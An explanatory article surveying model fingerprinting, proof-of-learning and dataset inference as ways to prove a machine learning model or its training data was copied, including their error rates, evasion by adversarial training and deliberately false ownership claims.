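# Fingerprinting and dataset inference as ways to prove a model was stolen

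## The problem as posed in 2021, and the first fingerprints

Model fingerprinting and dataset inference are two families of techniques for showing that one machine learning model derives from another. A model is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Developers train a model by having it make predictions on example data while an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. Good data is expensive to collect and label, and training takes a lot of computing, but copying a finished model costs far less.

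A company might train a model to classify medical scans, sell access to it online, and find a year later that a competitor's model behaves in much the same way, down to some of the same odd mistakes. The company might suspect a copy but never have given its model a watermark, a secret behaviour that an owner builds in before release to recognise copies later. Any evidence would then have to come from what the two models already contain. A fingerprint is an identifying property that a trained model already has and that the owner can find without changing the model.

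### Accuser, suspect and judge

The company is the accuser and its model is the source model. The competitor's model is the suspect model. A third party has to decide between them. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine learning governance, calls this party the trusted arbitrator. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) suggests a patent office or a court for the role. The arbitrator has to tell a derived model from an independent model, meaning one that another developer built for the same task without using the source model or its private data. Two competent teams working on the same kind of scans will produce models that agree on most of them, so agreement alone is weak evidence that one model was derived from the other.

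A model can be stolen in several ways. An insider can sell the weights, or malware can copy them. The thief may then fine-tune the stolen model (train it further) or prune it (delete its least important weights), which changes the file without changing much of what the model does. A thief can also copy a model without breaking in, by sending inputs to its public interface, recording the answers and training a new model on them. This method, called model extraction, is a form of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which developers also do with permission. Or the thief can steal the training data and train a model from scratch. Dataset inference suits this last case because it tests over many examples whether a suspect model contains knowledge of the owner's private training set. Membership inference is a related technique for guessing whether a single example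 was in the training set.

An investigator with white-box access to a model can see its weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Accusers have white-box access to their own model but usually only black-box access to the suspect's. Chandrasekaran and colleagues make a similar distinction for audits in general, and expect an auditor who can read code, logs and weights to verify claims much more easily than one who can only send queries.

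A test can wrongly identify an independent model as stolen (a false positive) or fail to identify a stolen one (a false negative). Someone can also cause either error deliberately. A dishonest accuser may construct a false claim, an accusation designed to succeed against an independent model. A thief who knows the test may use adaptive evasion, changing the stolen model so that the test fails to detect it.

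Statistical tests express the risk of accusing an innocent developer as a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if the suspect model were innocent. Suppose an accuser picks ten inputs on which independent models agree with the source model half the time, and the suspect model agrees on nine. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of agreement and disagreement, eleven contain nine or more matches, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. This figure depends on the assumed 50 percent agreement rate. If independent models agree on such inputs 80 percent of the time, perhaps because their developers all train on similar scans, the chance of nine or more matches rises to 0.38 and the evidence is nearly worthless. A p-value is also not the probability that the accused is innocent. An owner who tests 100 innocent models and accuses whenever the p-value falls below 0.01 should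 expect to accuse about one of them.

### Why the 2021 survey looked for proof after the fact

The survey argues that ownership matters for accountability as well as theft, because if nobody can prove who owns a model, nobody can hold the owner responsible when it fails. It still treats theft as the main threat to ownership, and holds that owners cannot prevent it.

Owners have tried to prevent extraction by giving less precise outputs, adding noise to answers, choosing at random among several models, blurring the answers to inputs near a decision boundary, and distorting outputs to mislead the thief's training algorithm. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, each of these either fails against a thief who adapts or makes the service worse for honest customers, because every answer from a reasonably accurate model reveals some of the information a thief needs.

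This claim relies on earlier work by the survey's first-named author. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) pointed out that extraction closely resembles active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Choosing well saves many labels. For example, a model might answer "no" below some threshold between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it. A learner given random labelled points needs on the order of a thousand to locate the threshold to within a thousandth, while a learner that picks its own points can halve the remaining interval with each query and needs about ten. Linear regression is easier still, because a model with d input features has d + 1 unknown values, and d + 1 well-chosen queries give a system of equations that the thief can solve for them.

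They found that, at Amazon's prices, nine cents' worth of queries was enough to extract most linear classifiers. When the service randomly altered some of its answers, the cost rose to $3.65. A defence that varied its answers according to the input held up better against active learners, but failed against an ordinary learner that didn't choose its queries strategically. They concluded that a defender might have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction.

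That conclusion is more cautious than the survey's inference from it that extraction is inevitable, and the experiments behind it covered only linear classifiers, support vector machines, decision trees and random forests, all much simpler than deep neural networks. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) goes further and argues that the success reported in the extraction literature is mostly due to the data the attackers already had. On this view, a thief with plenty of suitable data could achieve much of the same result without querying the victim's model, while extraction without such data is harder than the headline results suggest. Extraction seems easy for simple models and feasible for many larger ones, though its difficulty depends heavily on the thief's existing resources. Owners therefore have reason to want a way of proving theft afterwards.

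#### Watermarks and training records

Watermarking was the obvious candidate for proving theft. The owner picks some unusual inputs, assigns them arbitrary answers and includes them in the training data, so that a copy can later be identified because it gives the same answers. This is essentially a backdoor used for a benign purpose. It is weak against extraction because the thief trains the copy on the model's answers to ordinary inputs, which may never trigger the watermark. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) proposes training the model to handle the watermark and the ordinary task together, so that a thief cannot remove the watermark without damaging performance on the task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that this reduces the model's performance somewhat. Watermarking also cannot help an owner who did not add a watermark before the model was stolen.

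The survey's next suggestion, which is closer to that owner's situation, relies on secrets that a model's trainer has and a thief does not: the order in which training sampled the data, the training settings, the intermediate checkpoints and the weight values during training. Training involves a lot of randomness, so these are hard to guess from the finished model.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this observation into a procedure. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data points the algorithm used in between. In a dispute, a third-party verifier loads one saved state, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next saved state. Graphics processors introduce small random differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a set tolerance. Checking every step would mean repeating the whole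 training run, so the verifier checks only a selection, typically the largest changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief working backwards from the finished weights to a plausible history would need at least as much computing as honest training.

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues undercut this argument in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) by forging records with significantly less work. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that includes all seven inventors of the scheme, found forgeries that were more reliable and took even less work. Their attacks exploit the tolerance for noise and the practice of checking only some steps. In 2024, Chang and colleagues described the weakness in schemes of this type as still unfixed and proposed an alternative, and *Open Problems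 in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version robust to adversaries among its unsolved problems.

Even with perfect records, the medical-scan company would also struggle to prove that a competitor had extracted its model. A training log shows who produced a particular set of weights, and a competitor who extracted the model trained a new set. The competitor could have kept a genuine log of that training, even though the resulting model is a copy.

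#### Two calls for research, and a limit

At the end of their discussion of model ownership, Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that claiming a model and telling two models apart are two sides of the same problem. They say nobody knew whether existing measures, such as the distance between two models' weights or between their predictions, capture how close the models really are, and they ask for research on this. They also ask whether "intrinsic properties of the ML model can serve as its fingerprint", since most existing ways to detect extraction required the owner to change the training procedure.

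They discuss dataset inference separately. They say it can show that a suspect model learned from a particular training set, but that this establishes ownership of the model only as long as nobody except the owner has that set. If our company trained on a public collection of scans, or if the hospital that supplied its data also licensed the same data to the competitor, we would expect a positive result even if the competitor were innocent.

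An accuser who proves that a competitor used its data may still have to find a legal right that the competitor infringed. In most jurisdictions copyright does not protect facts, and it may not protect a collection of data whose arrangement shows no originality (the survey's example is an alphabetical phone book). It may not protect a model either, unless the builder can point to significant original work.

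### IPGuard: points near the decision boundary

Two research groups had already begun to address the survey's second request and had circulated their work in 2019, but the survey's 317 references include neither group's work.

Both groups built fingerprints using techniques for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. For example, a model may label a picture of a cat "dog" after a few imperceptible changes. An adversarial example is transferable if other models get it wrong too. Transferability makes models harder to defend against attack, but the pattern of which other models fail is potentially useful to an owner looking for evidence of theft.

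*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) starts from the idea that a classifier's decision boundary identifies it. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. The boundary consists of the inputs where the top two scores tie. As evidence, the owner wants inputs at a small, controlled distance from the boundary. Every decent model gives the same answer on inputs far from it, and even slight fine-tuning can change the answer on inputs exactly on it.

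To find one, the owner picks two classes, A and B, and a starting input that the source model assigns to A. Write a and b for the scores of those classes and c for the highest score among all the others. The owner then changes the input by gradient descent, which means moving it step by step against the gradient (the direction in which a quantity rises fastest), to bring this expression down to zero:

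max(0, a − b + k) + max(0, c − a)

The first part reaches zero once class B leads class A by at least k. The second reaches zero when no third class scores higher than A. The search ends at a point just across the border between A and B, and k sets the prediction margin, which is how far the point lies from that border. A larger k makes an altered copy more likely to still give the same answer, but it also makes an independent model more likely to give it.

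The owner repeats this until there are 100 points and stores them with the source model's answers. Testing a suspect model then takes 100 queries. The matching rate is the share of the suspect's answers that agree with the source model's, and a rate above some threshold counts as evidence of copying. The accuser needs only the suspect's answers, not its scores or weights, and the source model loses no accuracy because it isn't modified. Cao and colleagues contrast this with a watermarking method that lowered an image classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point with only 20 watermark inputs.

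They tested the method on three standard image datasets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they made 15 altered copies of the source model by fine-tuning, partial retraining and pruning, and trained 80 independent models. Fifty of the independent models had the same architecture and training data as the source model and differed only in their random initialization.

| Image collection | Altered copies | Lowest matching rate among copies | Independent models | Highest matching rate among independent models |
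|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.71 | 80 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 0.99 | 80 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.01 |

The gaps are wide, and the 50 near-twins make the CIFAR-10 result more impressive because they are the kind of innocent model most likely to cause a false positive. The copy that scored 0.71 had lost seven sixteenths of the filters in most of its layers, and the copies with milder alterations all scored 0.85 or above. Still, finding no false positives among 80 innocent models is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 4 percent, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). Even that figure assumes the 80 are a fair sample of the models an accuser would meet.

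The larger gap in the evidence is extraction, the attack that mattered most to a company selling online access to its model. Every copy in these experiments began as the source model's own weights. Cao and colleagues say they did not test extraction attacks because they lacked the resources, and they name distillation as a possible way for a thief to move the boundary without losing accuracy.

### Conferrable examples: errors that only copies inherit

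Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) addressed extraction directly in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that an extracted copy should pick up some of the source model's particular weaknesses, because it learns from that model's answers, which are sometimes wrong, while an independent model learns from correct labels. There should therefore be adversarial examples, which they call conferrable, that fool the source model and its copies but not independent models.

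They measure the property with a simple score:

conferrability = (share of copies fooled) × (1 − share of independent models fooled)

A model counts as fooled if it gives the same wrong answer as the source model. An example that fools 90 percent of copies and 20 percent of independent models scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, and one that fools every model scores zero.

The owner cannot know these shares for models other people have trained, so the owner estimates them by training 18 copies on the source model's answers and 18 independent models on the correct labels. The owner then combines all 36 into a single model whose output approximates the conferrability score, and searches for small changes to ordinary images that raise this output. The search also favors changes that move the source model away from its original answer and keep the copies in agreement with the source model. The owner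 discards any example that scores below 0.95 on the 36 models, and the rest form the fingerprint. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it these examples, counts the matches and compares the share with a threshold, as in IPGuard.

On CIFAR-10, the fingerprint separated unseen extracted copies from unseen independent models with an area under the curve of 1.0, meaning that every copy scored higher than every independent model. Random guessing would give 0.5. The paper's own reimplementation of IPGuard reached only 0.63 on the same task. IPGuard's evidence had looked strong for stolen weights, but when the thief trained a new model, its boundary points matched almost as often for independent models (16.3 percent) as for copies (17.6 percent).

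The perfect score suggests a wider gap between copies and independent models than the study found. Independent models matched more than half of the fingerprint on average, whereas random guessing among ten classes would match 10 percent. Lukas and colleagues attribute this partly to the kind of mistakes involved. Many of the images are altered so that a cat is classified as a dog or a car as a truck, and a model that misclassifies an altered cat will probably label it a dog, whoever trained it. Models that share training data also tend to share weaknesses. At the level of image change studied most closely, well-trained copies matched about 30 percentage points more of the fingerprint than independent models did, and the threshold for an accusation was 75 percent agreement.

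This is the same problem as in the ten-input example above. If a suspect model matched on 55 of 100 examples, when guessing would give ten, the p-value would be tiny, but the model might well be innocent. The accuser has to compare the suspect with real independent models, and the quality of the test depends on how well the accuser's home-made models represent them. The 18 models seem to have been too few, because the examples scored almost perfectly on the models used to create them but averaged 0.49 on new models, even at the most favourable setting.

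Lukas and colleagues also found two ways to defeat their own test. In the first, the thief extracts the model with adversarial training, a technique that teaches a model to resist altered inputs. Agreement with the fingerprint dropped to 15 percent, far below the threshold, and the copy's accuracy of 89.75 percent was no worse than the source model's 89.30. In the second, the thief takes a model already trained on other images and adapts it using the source model's answers on CIFAR-10 pictures. This also removed the fingerprint without lowering accuracy, but the attack failed when the thief had only similar pictures instead of the owner's. If *Beyond Labeling Oracles* is right that extraction works best for thieves who already hold good data, this fingerprint is most likely to miss the thieves with the best chance of success.

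Other attempts to defeat the fingerprint failed. It survived when the thief had correct labels for up to half of the data, and pruning 90 percent of the weights damaged the copy too much to be worthwhile. A filter meant to detect and refuse the owner's test queries did only somewhat better than chance when the image changes were small. But a thief needs only one method that works, and adversarial training was already well known in 2019.

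The computation required is another obstacle. Training 36 extra models takes little computation when they only sort small pictures into ten classes. It would be infeasible for a model that took months to train, and the owner would have to use fewer or smaller stand-ins.

Neither group derived a p-value or proved a limit on false positives. Cao and colleagues showed that a good threshold existed for the models they tried, and Lukas and colleagues set theirs by experiment. Researchers still work on fingerprints of this kind, as in *IrisFP* (2026), but theory has come slowly. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) presents what it describes as the first theoretical analysis of any model fingerprinting scheme's guarantees, and the analysis covers only a simple copy-detection task.

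## Dataset inference and its error rates, 2021 to 2025

Both early fingerprints used inputs near a model's decision boundary, which a thief could move. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) tests instead for knowledge gained from the training data, which should be harder to remove. A thief wants the model for that knowledge, so any copy that works well should keep some of it, however the thief made the copy. The owner compares the suspect model's behaviour on the private training examples with its behaviour on similar public ones. Only the owner can run this test, because only the owner knows which examples were in the private training set.

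Dataset inference relies on a model's prediction margin. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, which leaves a model slightly more certain about them than about new ones. Maini and colleagues expected copies to inherit some of this extra margin. It is too small to identify a single training example reliably, but it may be detectable in an average over many.

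### Why many examples succeed where one fails

"Dataset Inference: Ownership Resolution in Machine Learning" (2021) analyzes dataset inference in a linear model simple enough to solve by hand. Each input has one part that reveals the correct label, +1 or −1, and a second part made of D random numbers with variance σ² that are unrelated to the label. The classifier passes once over m training examples and adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The weights for the second part are therefore a sum of the noise in all m examples.

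The margin here is the label times the model's output. A new example's noise is unrelated to that sum and contributes nothing on average. A training example's noise is already in the sum, and noise multiplied by itself is positive, so the average margin on training examples is higher by

Dσ²

The noise from the other training examples makes individual margins vary far more than this. With m = 50,000 and D = 900, the gap is 900σ² and the standard deviation is about 6,700σ². Maini and colleagues give the probability that membership inference judges one example correctly as

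1 − Φ(−√(D/2m))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For these values the formula gives 0.538, although the paper prints 0.526. Strictly, the formula is the chance that a random training example has a larger margin than a random new one, which the proof uses as an upper limit. Judging one example against a cutoff halfway between the two averages succeeds with probability 0.527, which probably explains the printed figure. Either way, the guess is barely better than a coin toss.

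Dataset inference averages over all m private examples and compares the result with the average over m new ones. The variance of a single margin grows in proportion to m, but averaging divides it by m, so the size of the training set cancels out:

1 − Φ(−√D/(2√2))

With D = 900, the chance of error is about 10⁻²⁶ if the owner uses all 50,000 private examples. However, an owner in a dispute would want to reveal perhaps 50, and then m no longer cancels.

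### From margins to a verdict

Deep networks have no such formula for the margin, so the owner has to estimate it. With white-box access, the owner can use MinGD, which uses gradient descent to find the smallest change to an example that makes the model assign it to each of the other classes. MinGD measures the size of each change in three ways, which gives 30 distances per example for ten classes.

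Blind Walk needs only the suspect model's answers. The owner picks a random direction, moves the example step by step in that direction until the answer changes, and records the distance. Thirty walks again give 30 distances. Blind Walk usually worked better than MinGD, even though it uses less information. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because even training examples have adversarial examples close to them. MinGD finds these, while random walks measure the typical distance to the boundary.

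The owner first takes these measurements on the source model for both private and public examples, then trains a small network, the confidence regressor, to give private examples lower scores than public ones. The owner then measures the suspect model in the same way, feeds the distances to the regressor, and compares the average scores of the two groups with a t-test, which weighs the difference between the averages against the variation within each group. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, the owner declares the model stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the test cannot show that a model was not stolen.

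### Six kinds of theft

Maini and colleagues tried six attacks. In two, the thief had the private data and used it to distill the source model or to train a different architecture from scratch. In two more, the thief had the source model and either fine-tuned it on public images or distilled it using only synthetic images. The researchers designed the synthetic-image attack, called "zero-shot", to evade the test. In the last two, the thief could only query the source model, and trained a copy on its full scores or on its top answer alone. The p-values below come from tests with just ten private examples.

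| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model itself | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Distilled with private data | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Different architecture, private data | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Zero-shot | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Fine-tuned | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extracted from top answers | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
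| Extracted from full scores | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent control | 1 | 0.675 | 0.545 | 1 |

The weakest results are for query-based extraction on CIFAR-100 with Blind Walk, where the p-value was about 0.1. The medical-scan company is in this situation, because its competitor had only bought access and its own investigators can only send queries. Using more examples lowers the p-value, and in most of the scenarios fewer than 50 brought it below 0.01. For the copy extracted from full scores, about 40 private examples were enough with Blind Walk and 20 with MinGD.

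Testing 100 examples with Blind Walk takes up to 30,000 queries, compared with 100 for IPGuard. Ten distances per example instead of 30 were usually enough, which would cut the number of queries by about two thirds. The owner also gives the private examples to whoever runs the suspect model, which could be a serious problem if they are patients' scans.

On ImageNet, Maini and colleagues treated one public model as the source and two others, AlexNet and Inception V3, as suspects. Ten training images were enough to flag both, with p-values of about 10⁻³ or lower. Neither suspect was copied from the source, but all three models had trained on the same public images. The experiment therefore illustrates the survey's warning that the method establishes ownership only if nobody else has the data.

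### An innocent model that fails the test

The control model in the table passed easily, but Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found a flaw in it. The model was trained on the CIFAR test images, which also served as the public examples for both training the regressor and the final comparison. Models tend to have larger margins on images they were trained on, so this control probably had larger margins on the public images, making an accusation less likely.

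The 2021 paper includes a control without this problem. In an experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one model was trained only on a separate set of extra images. Testing it with ten private examples gave a p-value of 0.31. When the training set also included 30 percent of the owner's images, the p-value fell to 0.008.

Szyller and colleagues built a harder control by splitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two random halves. The owner trained on one half and an independent developer on the other, while the test images again served as the public set. Both models reached 87 percent accuracy. With ten private examples, Blind Walk gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸ for the owner's model and about 10⁻⁸ for the independent one. On CIFAR-100, the independent model's p-value was about 10⁻². Revealing up to 100 examples strengthened the false accusation against the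 independent model, which suggests a systematic bias rather than chance.

Szyller and colleagues attribute the error to the similar margins of models trained on the same kind of data. This explains why the independent model resembled the source model, but not why its margins differed between the owner's images and the public ones, since it had trained on neither. If both sets were fair samples from one distribution, a valid t-test would rarely find a difference. The official training and test images may differ slightly, or the regressor may have learned quirks of particular images. They tried giving the regressor more data, including some of the independent developer's, and doubling its layers, but the p-values stayed at about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷. An owner following the published procedure would have accused an innocent developer, and on stronger evidence than the original study had against its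 extracted copies.

#### How much the theory adds

Szyller and colleagues also returned to the linear model and asked what happens when the owner reveals only k of the m private examples. The probability of a false positive becomes

1 − Φ(√(kD)/(2√(2m)))

The calculation uses D = 10 because it is for a version of the model with a weak signal and strong noise, where a large D ruins accuracy. In that version, a classifier with D = 900 could be right at most 63 percent of the time. With D = 10 and m = 50,000, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.486 for 50 revealed examples and 0.309 for 10,000. If the owner reveals everything, k equals m and the formula reduces to the error rate in the 2021 paper, which is 0.13 for D = 10. The small D only partly explains the high rates, because revealing 50 examples with the original D = 900 still gives a false positive rate of 0.37.

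These rates assume a cutoff halfway between the averages expected for stolen and independent models. The procedure itself uses a t-test, which sets its cutoff to limit false positives, so with too few examples it should mostly return "inconclusive". The formula's error rate of nearly one half at 50 examples therefore shows how little information they carry in the linear model, but it doesn't predict how often the t-test would accuse innocent developers.

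They claim a stronger result for neural networks. Their theorem is that if two networks with the same architecture train on separate samples from one distribution, the networks' expected margins differ by at most a small amount with probability at least one half. They conclude that dataset inference will produce false positives at least half the time, however many examples the owner reveals.

The proof doesn't establish this. It treats both trained networks as random variations on a common network, small enough to keep their outputs close. Networks that two developers train separately may differ far more. The theorem also compares two models with each other, while the t-test compares one model's margins on two sets of examples. If two models did have identical margins, the test would return the same verdict for both, but that verdict could be "inconclusive", which would be a missed theft.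 The split of CIFAR-10 is much better evidence of false positives than the theorem.

### Evasion by adversarial training

Adversarial training, which had already defeated conferrable examples, also works against Blind Walk. Szyller and colleagues tested it in what should be the easiest case for the owner, where the thief trains the same architecture on the stolen private data. The thief replaces each training image with a version altered to fool the model, which makes the margins more uniform. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test detected neither theft.

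Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the thief's model from 92 to 86 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 73 to 60 percent on CIFAR-100. Many buyers would notice the second drop. Szyller and colleagues point to newer forms of adversarial training that reduce accuracy less, and suggest that a thief with more data could recover some of the remaining loss. Raising the limit on the random walks from 50 steps to 200, the owner's obvious response, still didn't expose the copies.

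A thief who has copied only the weights may lack the data needed for adversarial training. Szyller and colleagues did not test MinGD, which requires white-box access, so it might still catch some thieves if a court orders that access. The owner would first have to persuade the court to hear the case, probably with a black-box test.

### Encoders without decision boundaries

A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled data and turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which other developers use for their own tasks. Like many models, it doesn't sort inputs into classes, so it has no decision boundary and no margin. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the margin with a measure of how typical a representation is.

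An arbitrator splits the owner's private data in two, runs the first part through the suspect encoder, and fits a Gaussian mixture model, a combination of bell-shaped clusters, to the resulting representations. If the encoder derives from the private data, the second part should fit these clusters better than unseen test data does. Across three image collections, p-values were 0.04 or lower for stolen encoders and 0.075 to 0.62 for independent ones.

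However, the independent encoders had all trained on different image collections from the owner's. None had trained on other examples from the same distribution, as Szyller and colleagues' innocent models had. As a precaution relevant to false positives, Dziedzic and colleagues merged and reshuffled the official SVHN training and test sets, because the two differ in distribution and would otherwise violate the test's central assumption.

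### From "was my model stolen" to "was my data used"

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used dataset inference to test whether a language model was trained on particular text, rather than whether the model was stolen. The accuser is typically a writer who suspects that a company trained a model on their books, and who may never have owned a model. The researchers tested only models trained directly on the text, so their results provide little evidence about whether the method would detect a model distilled from another language model.

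Maini and colleagues first showed how easily membership inference tests go wrong. A leading method had seemed able to distinguish Wikipedia text from before 2023, which the tested models had trained on, from newer text, with an area under the curve of about 0.7. The researchers replaced the older text with other old Wikipedia passages that the models had never trained on, and the score was still 0.7, because the method was detecting the age of the text. When both groups came from the same period, it did little better than chance.

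The accuser needs a held-out set, which is text from the same distribution as the suspect text that the model certainly hasn't trained on. A writer might use unpublished drafts. The arbitrator computes 52 membership scores for each passage, most of them based on how well the suspect model predicts the text. The arbitrator then fits a linear model on half of the passages to learn which scores separate the two sets, and runs a t-test on the other half to check whether the separation holds up. This method requires the suspect model's loss, a measure of its prediction error that commercial services often don't reveal. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version that needs only the model's output tokens.

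Maini and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, on 20 parts of its published training collection, the Pile. With 1,000 passages, the largest model's p-value was below 0.1 for every part it had trained on. Comparisons between two unseen sets produced no false positives. The 0.1 threshold was stricter than it would be for a single run, because they combined the p-values from ten runs with a formula whose result is never lower than the largest of the ten. One low p-value therefore could not produce a positive result on its own.

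These experiments used randomly divided data, which few writers have. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tried a more realistic case with 1,400 posts by one blogger. They shuffled the posts, trained a model on some of them, and compared two groups of posts left out of training. The 2024 test wrongly indicated that one group had been in the training data, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. Because each post has its own subject and vocabulary, the groups still differed slightly after shuffling. An accuser could also create such a difference on purpose.

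When a writer has no suitable held-out text, researchers can generate it. They fine-tune a language model on some of the writer's passages and have it write new endings for the others. The real endings then serve as the suspect text and the synthetic endings as the held-out text. Synthetic text differs from real text whatever the suspect model trained on, so the researchers train two classifiers to distinguish the real endings from the synthetic ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does significantly better, the suspect model has probably trained on the real endings.

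This removed the false positive on the blog, where the p-value for unseen posts was 0.13. On 16 parts of the Pile, the method identified all the training text at a threshold of 0.05 and made no false accusations. The paper says every p-value for unseen data was above 0.1, but its table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09, which would have counted as false positives under the threshold used in 2024.

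*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) independently checked whether the 2024 test, its synthetic version and a third method could detect that a model had trained on a benchmark's questions. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. With 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, the 2024 test was right in 28 of 32 cases and the synthetic version in 12. The synthetic version missed all 16 cases of real training and wrongly flagged unseen posts from the forum Hacker News at all four model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues attribute these errors to having too little text to train a good generator.

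The 2024 test did well here because it had a properly matched held-out set. It produced false positives when the held-out set differed in distribution from the set being tested. Researchers are still trying to do without a held-out set, as in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026). No version of the test has yet proved reliable for a writer who has only a few thousand passages and no unpublished work in the same style to compare them with.

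## False claims against models that were not stolen, 2023 to 2026

The false positives described so far came from honest accusers who followed a published procedure. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked what a dishonest accuser could do. Designers of ownership tests had mostly tried to ensure that rightful owners could prove theft, and had paid much less attention to protecting innocent developers from deliberately false accusations. A court could hardly rely on a test without knowing whether it offered that protection.

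### The general form of a claim

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes (11 watermarks and five fingerprints) and fitted all of them to one pattern. The accuser submits a trigger set, a list of inputs with the outputs a copy should give. In most schemes these outputs are wrong answers, because any competent model would give the right ones. The accuser also registers a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the source model and the trigger set so nobody can change them later, and a trusted service records the date. In a dispute, the judge runs the source and suspect models on the trigger set and measures how often each gives the expected output. The judge accepts the claim if both match rates exceed a threshold, the commitment matches the submitted model and trigger set, and the accuser's date is earlier than any date the suspect has registered.

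Few of the schemes required a dated commitment. Liu and colleagues added this requirement to make their own attack harder. It stops an accuser from studying a suspect model and then building evidence to fit it, but not from preparing evidence in advance that will match models nobody has trained yet.

### Evidence prepared in advance

Transferable adversarial examples make this possible. The accuser gathers data similar to what a future competitor will use, trains a source model and several other models on it, and then alters ordinary images until all of these models get them wrong. For an altered image x whose true label is y, the accuser increases

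L(source model, x, y) + average of L(other model, x, y)

where L is the loss, or prediction error. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises this sum, within a limit that keeps the picture recognisable. The accuser registers the images with their wrong labels and waits. A competitor who later trains a model on similar data will probably end up with one that makes many of the same mistakes.

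An owner using the conferrable examples of Lukas and colleagues is supposed to search for errors that copies of the model share and independent models avoid. A dishonest owner can make a false claim by not requiring that independent models avoid the errors.

False claims based on dataset inference require a different method, because the test compares prediction margins on private and public examples. The accuser alters the private examples so that they lie further from the source model's decision boundary, then trains the confidence regressor on the altered versions. The effect also transfers to independent models, which have larger margins on the altered examples than on the public ones. This difference looks like evidence that they learned from the accuser's data.

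### Six schemes and three thresholds

Whether a false claim succeeds depends on where the judge sets the threshold. A judge can train some independent models and use the highest match rate among them as the threshold, which catches most thieves but makes false claims easy. Using the lowest match rate among extracted copies catches fewer thieves but makes false claims harder. Liu and colleagues consider the average of the two, the "mixed" threshold, the most sensible in practice.

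They attacked six schemes, four of which were watermarks: a backdoor watermark by Adi and colleagues, the entangled watermarks described earlier, a watermark by Li and colleagues designed to resist forgery, and DAWN, which alters a small share of the answers a service gives its customers. The other two were conferrable examples and dataset inference. The table shows the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, in which the source and suspect models had different architectures and were trained on separate images. The figures are match rates in percent, except those for dataset inference, which are a normalised measure of the difference between private and public examples.

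| Scheme | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi's watermark | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Entangled watermarks | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Li's watermark | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Conferrable examples | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

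Every false claim passed the mixed threshold, both in this setting and on ten classes of ImageNet. Liu and colleagues report that only Li's watermark resisted false claims at the extracted threshold, although by their own figures DAWN also did in this one setting. Li's watermark resisted them because its threshold was 100 percent, which also lets a thief escape if the copy misses a single trigger input.

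Even with honest evidence, no threshold for dataset inference could have separated every independent model from every extracted copy, because at least one independent model scored 90.0 and at least one extracted copy scored only 72.8. This agrees with the accidental false positives that Szyller and colleagues found.

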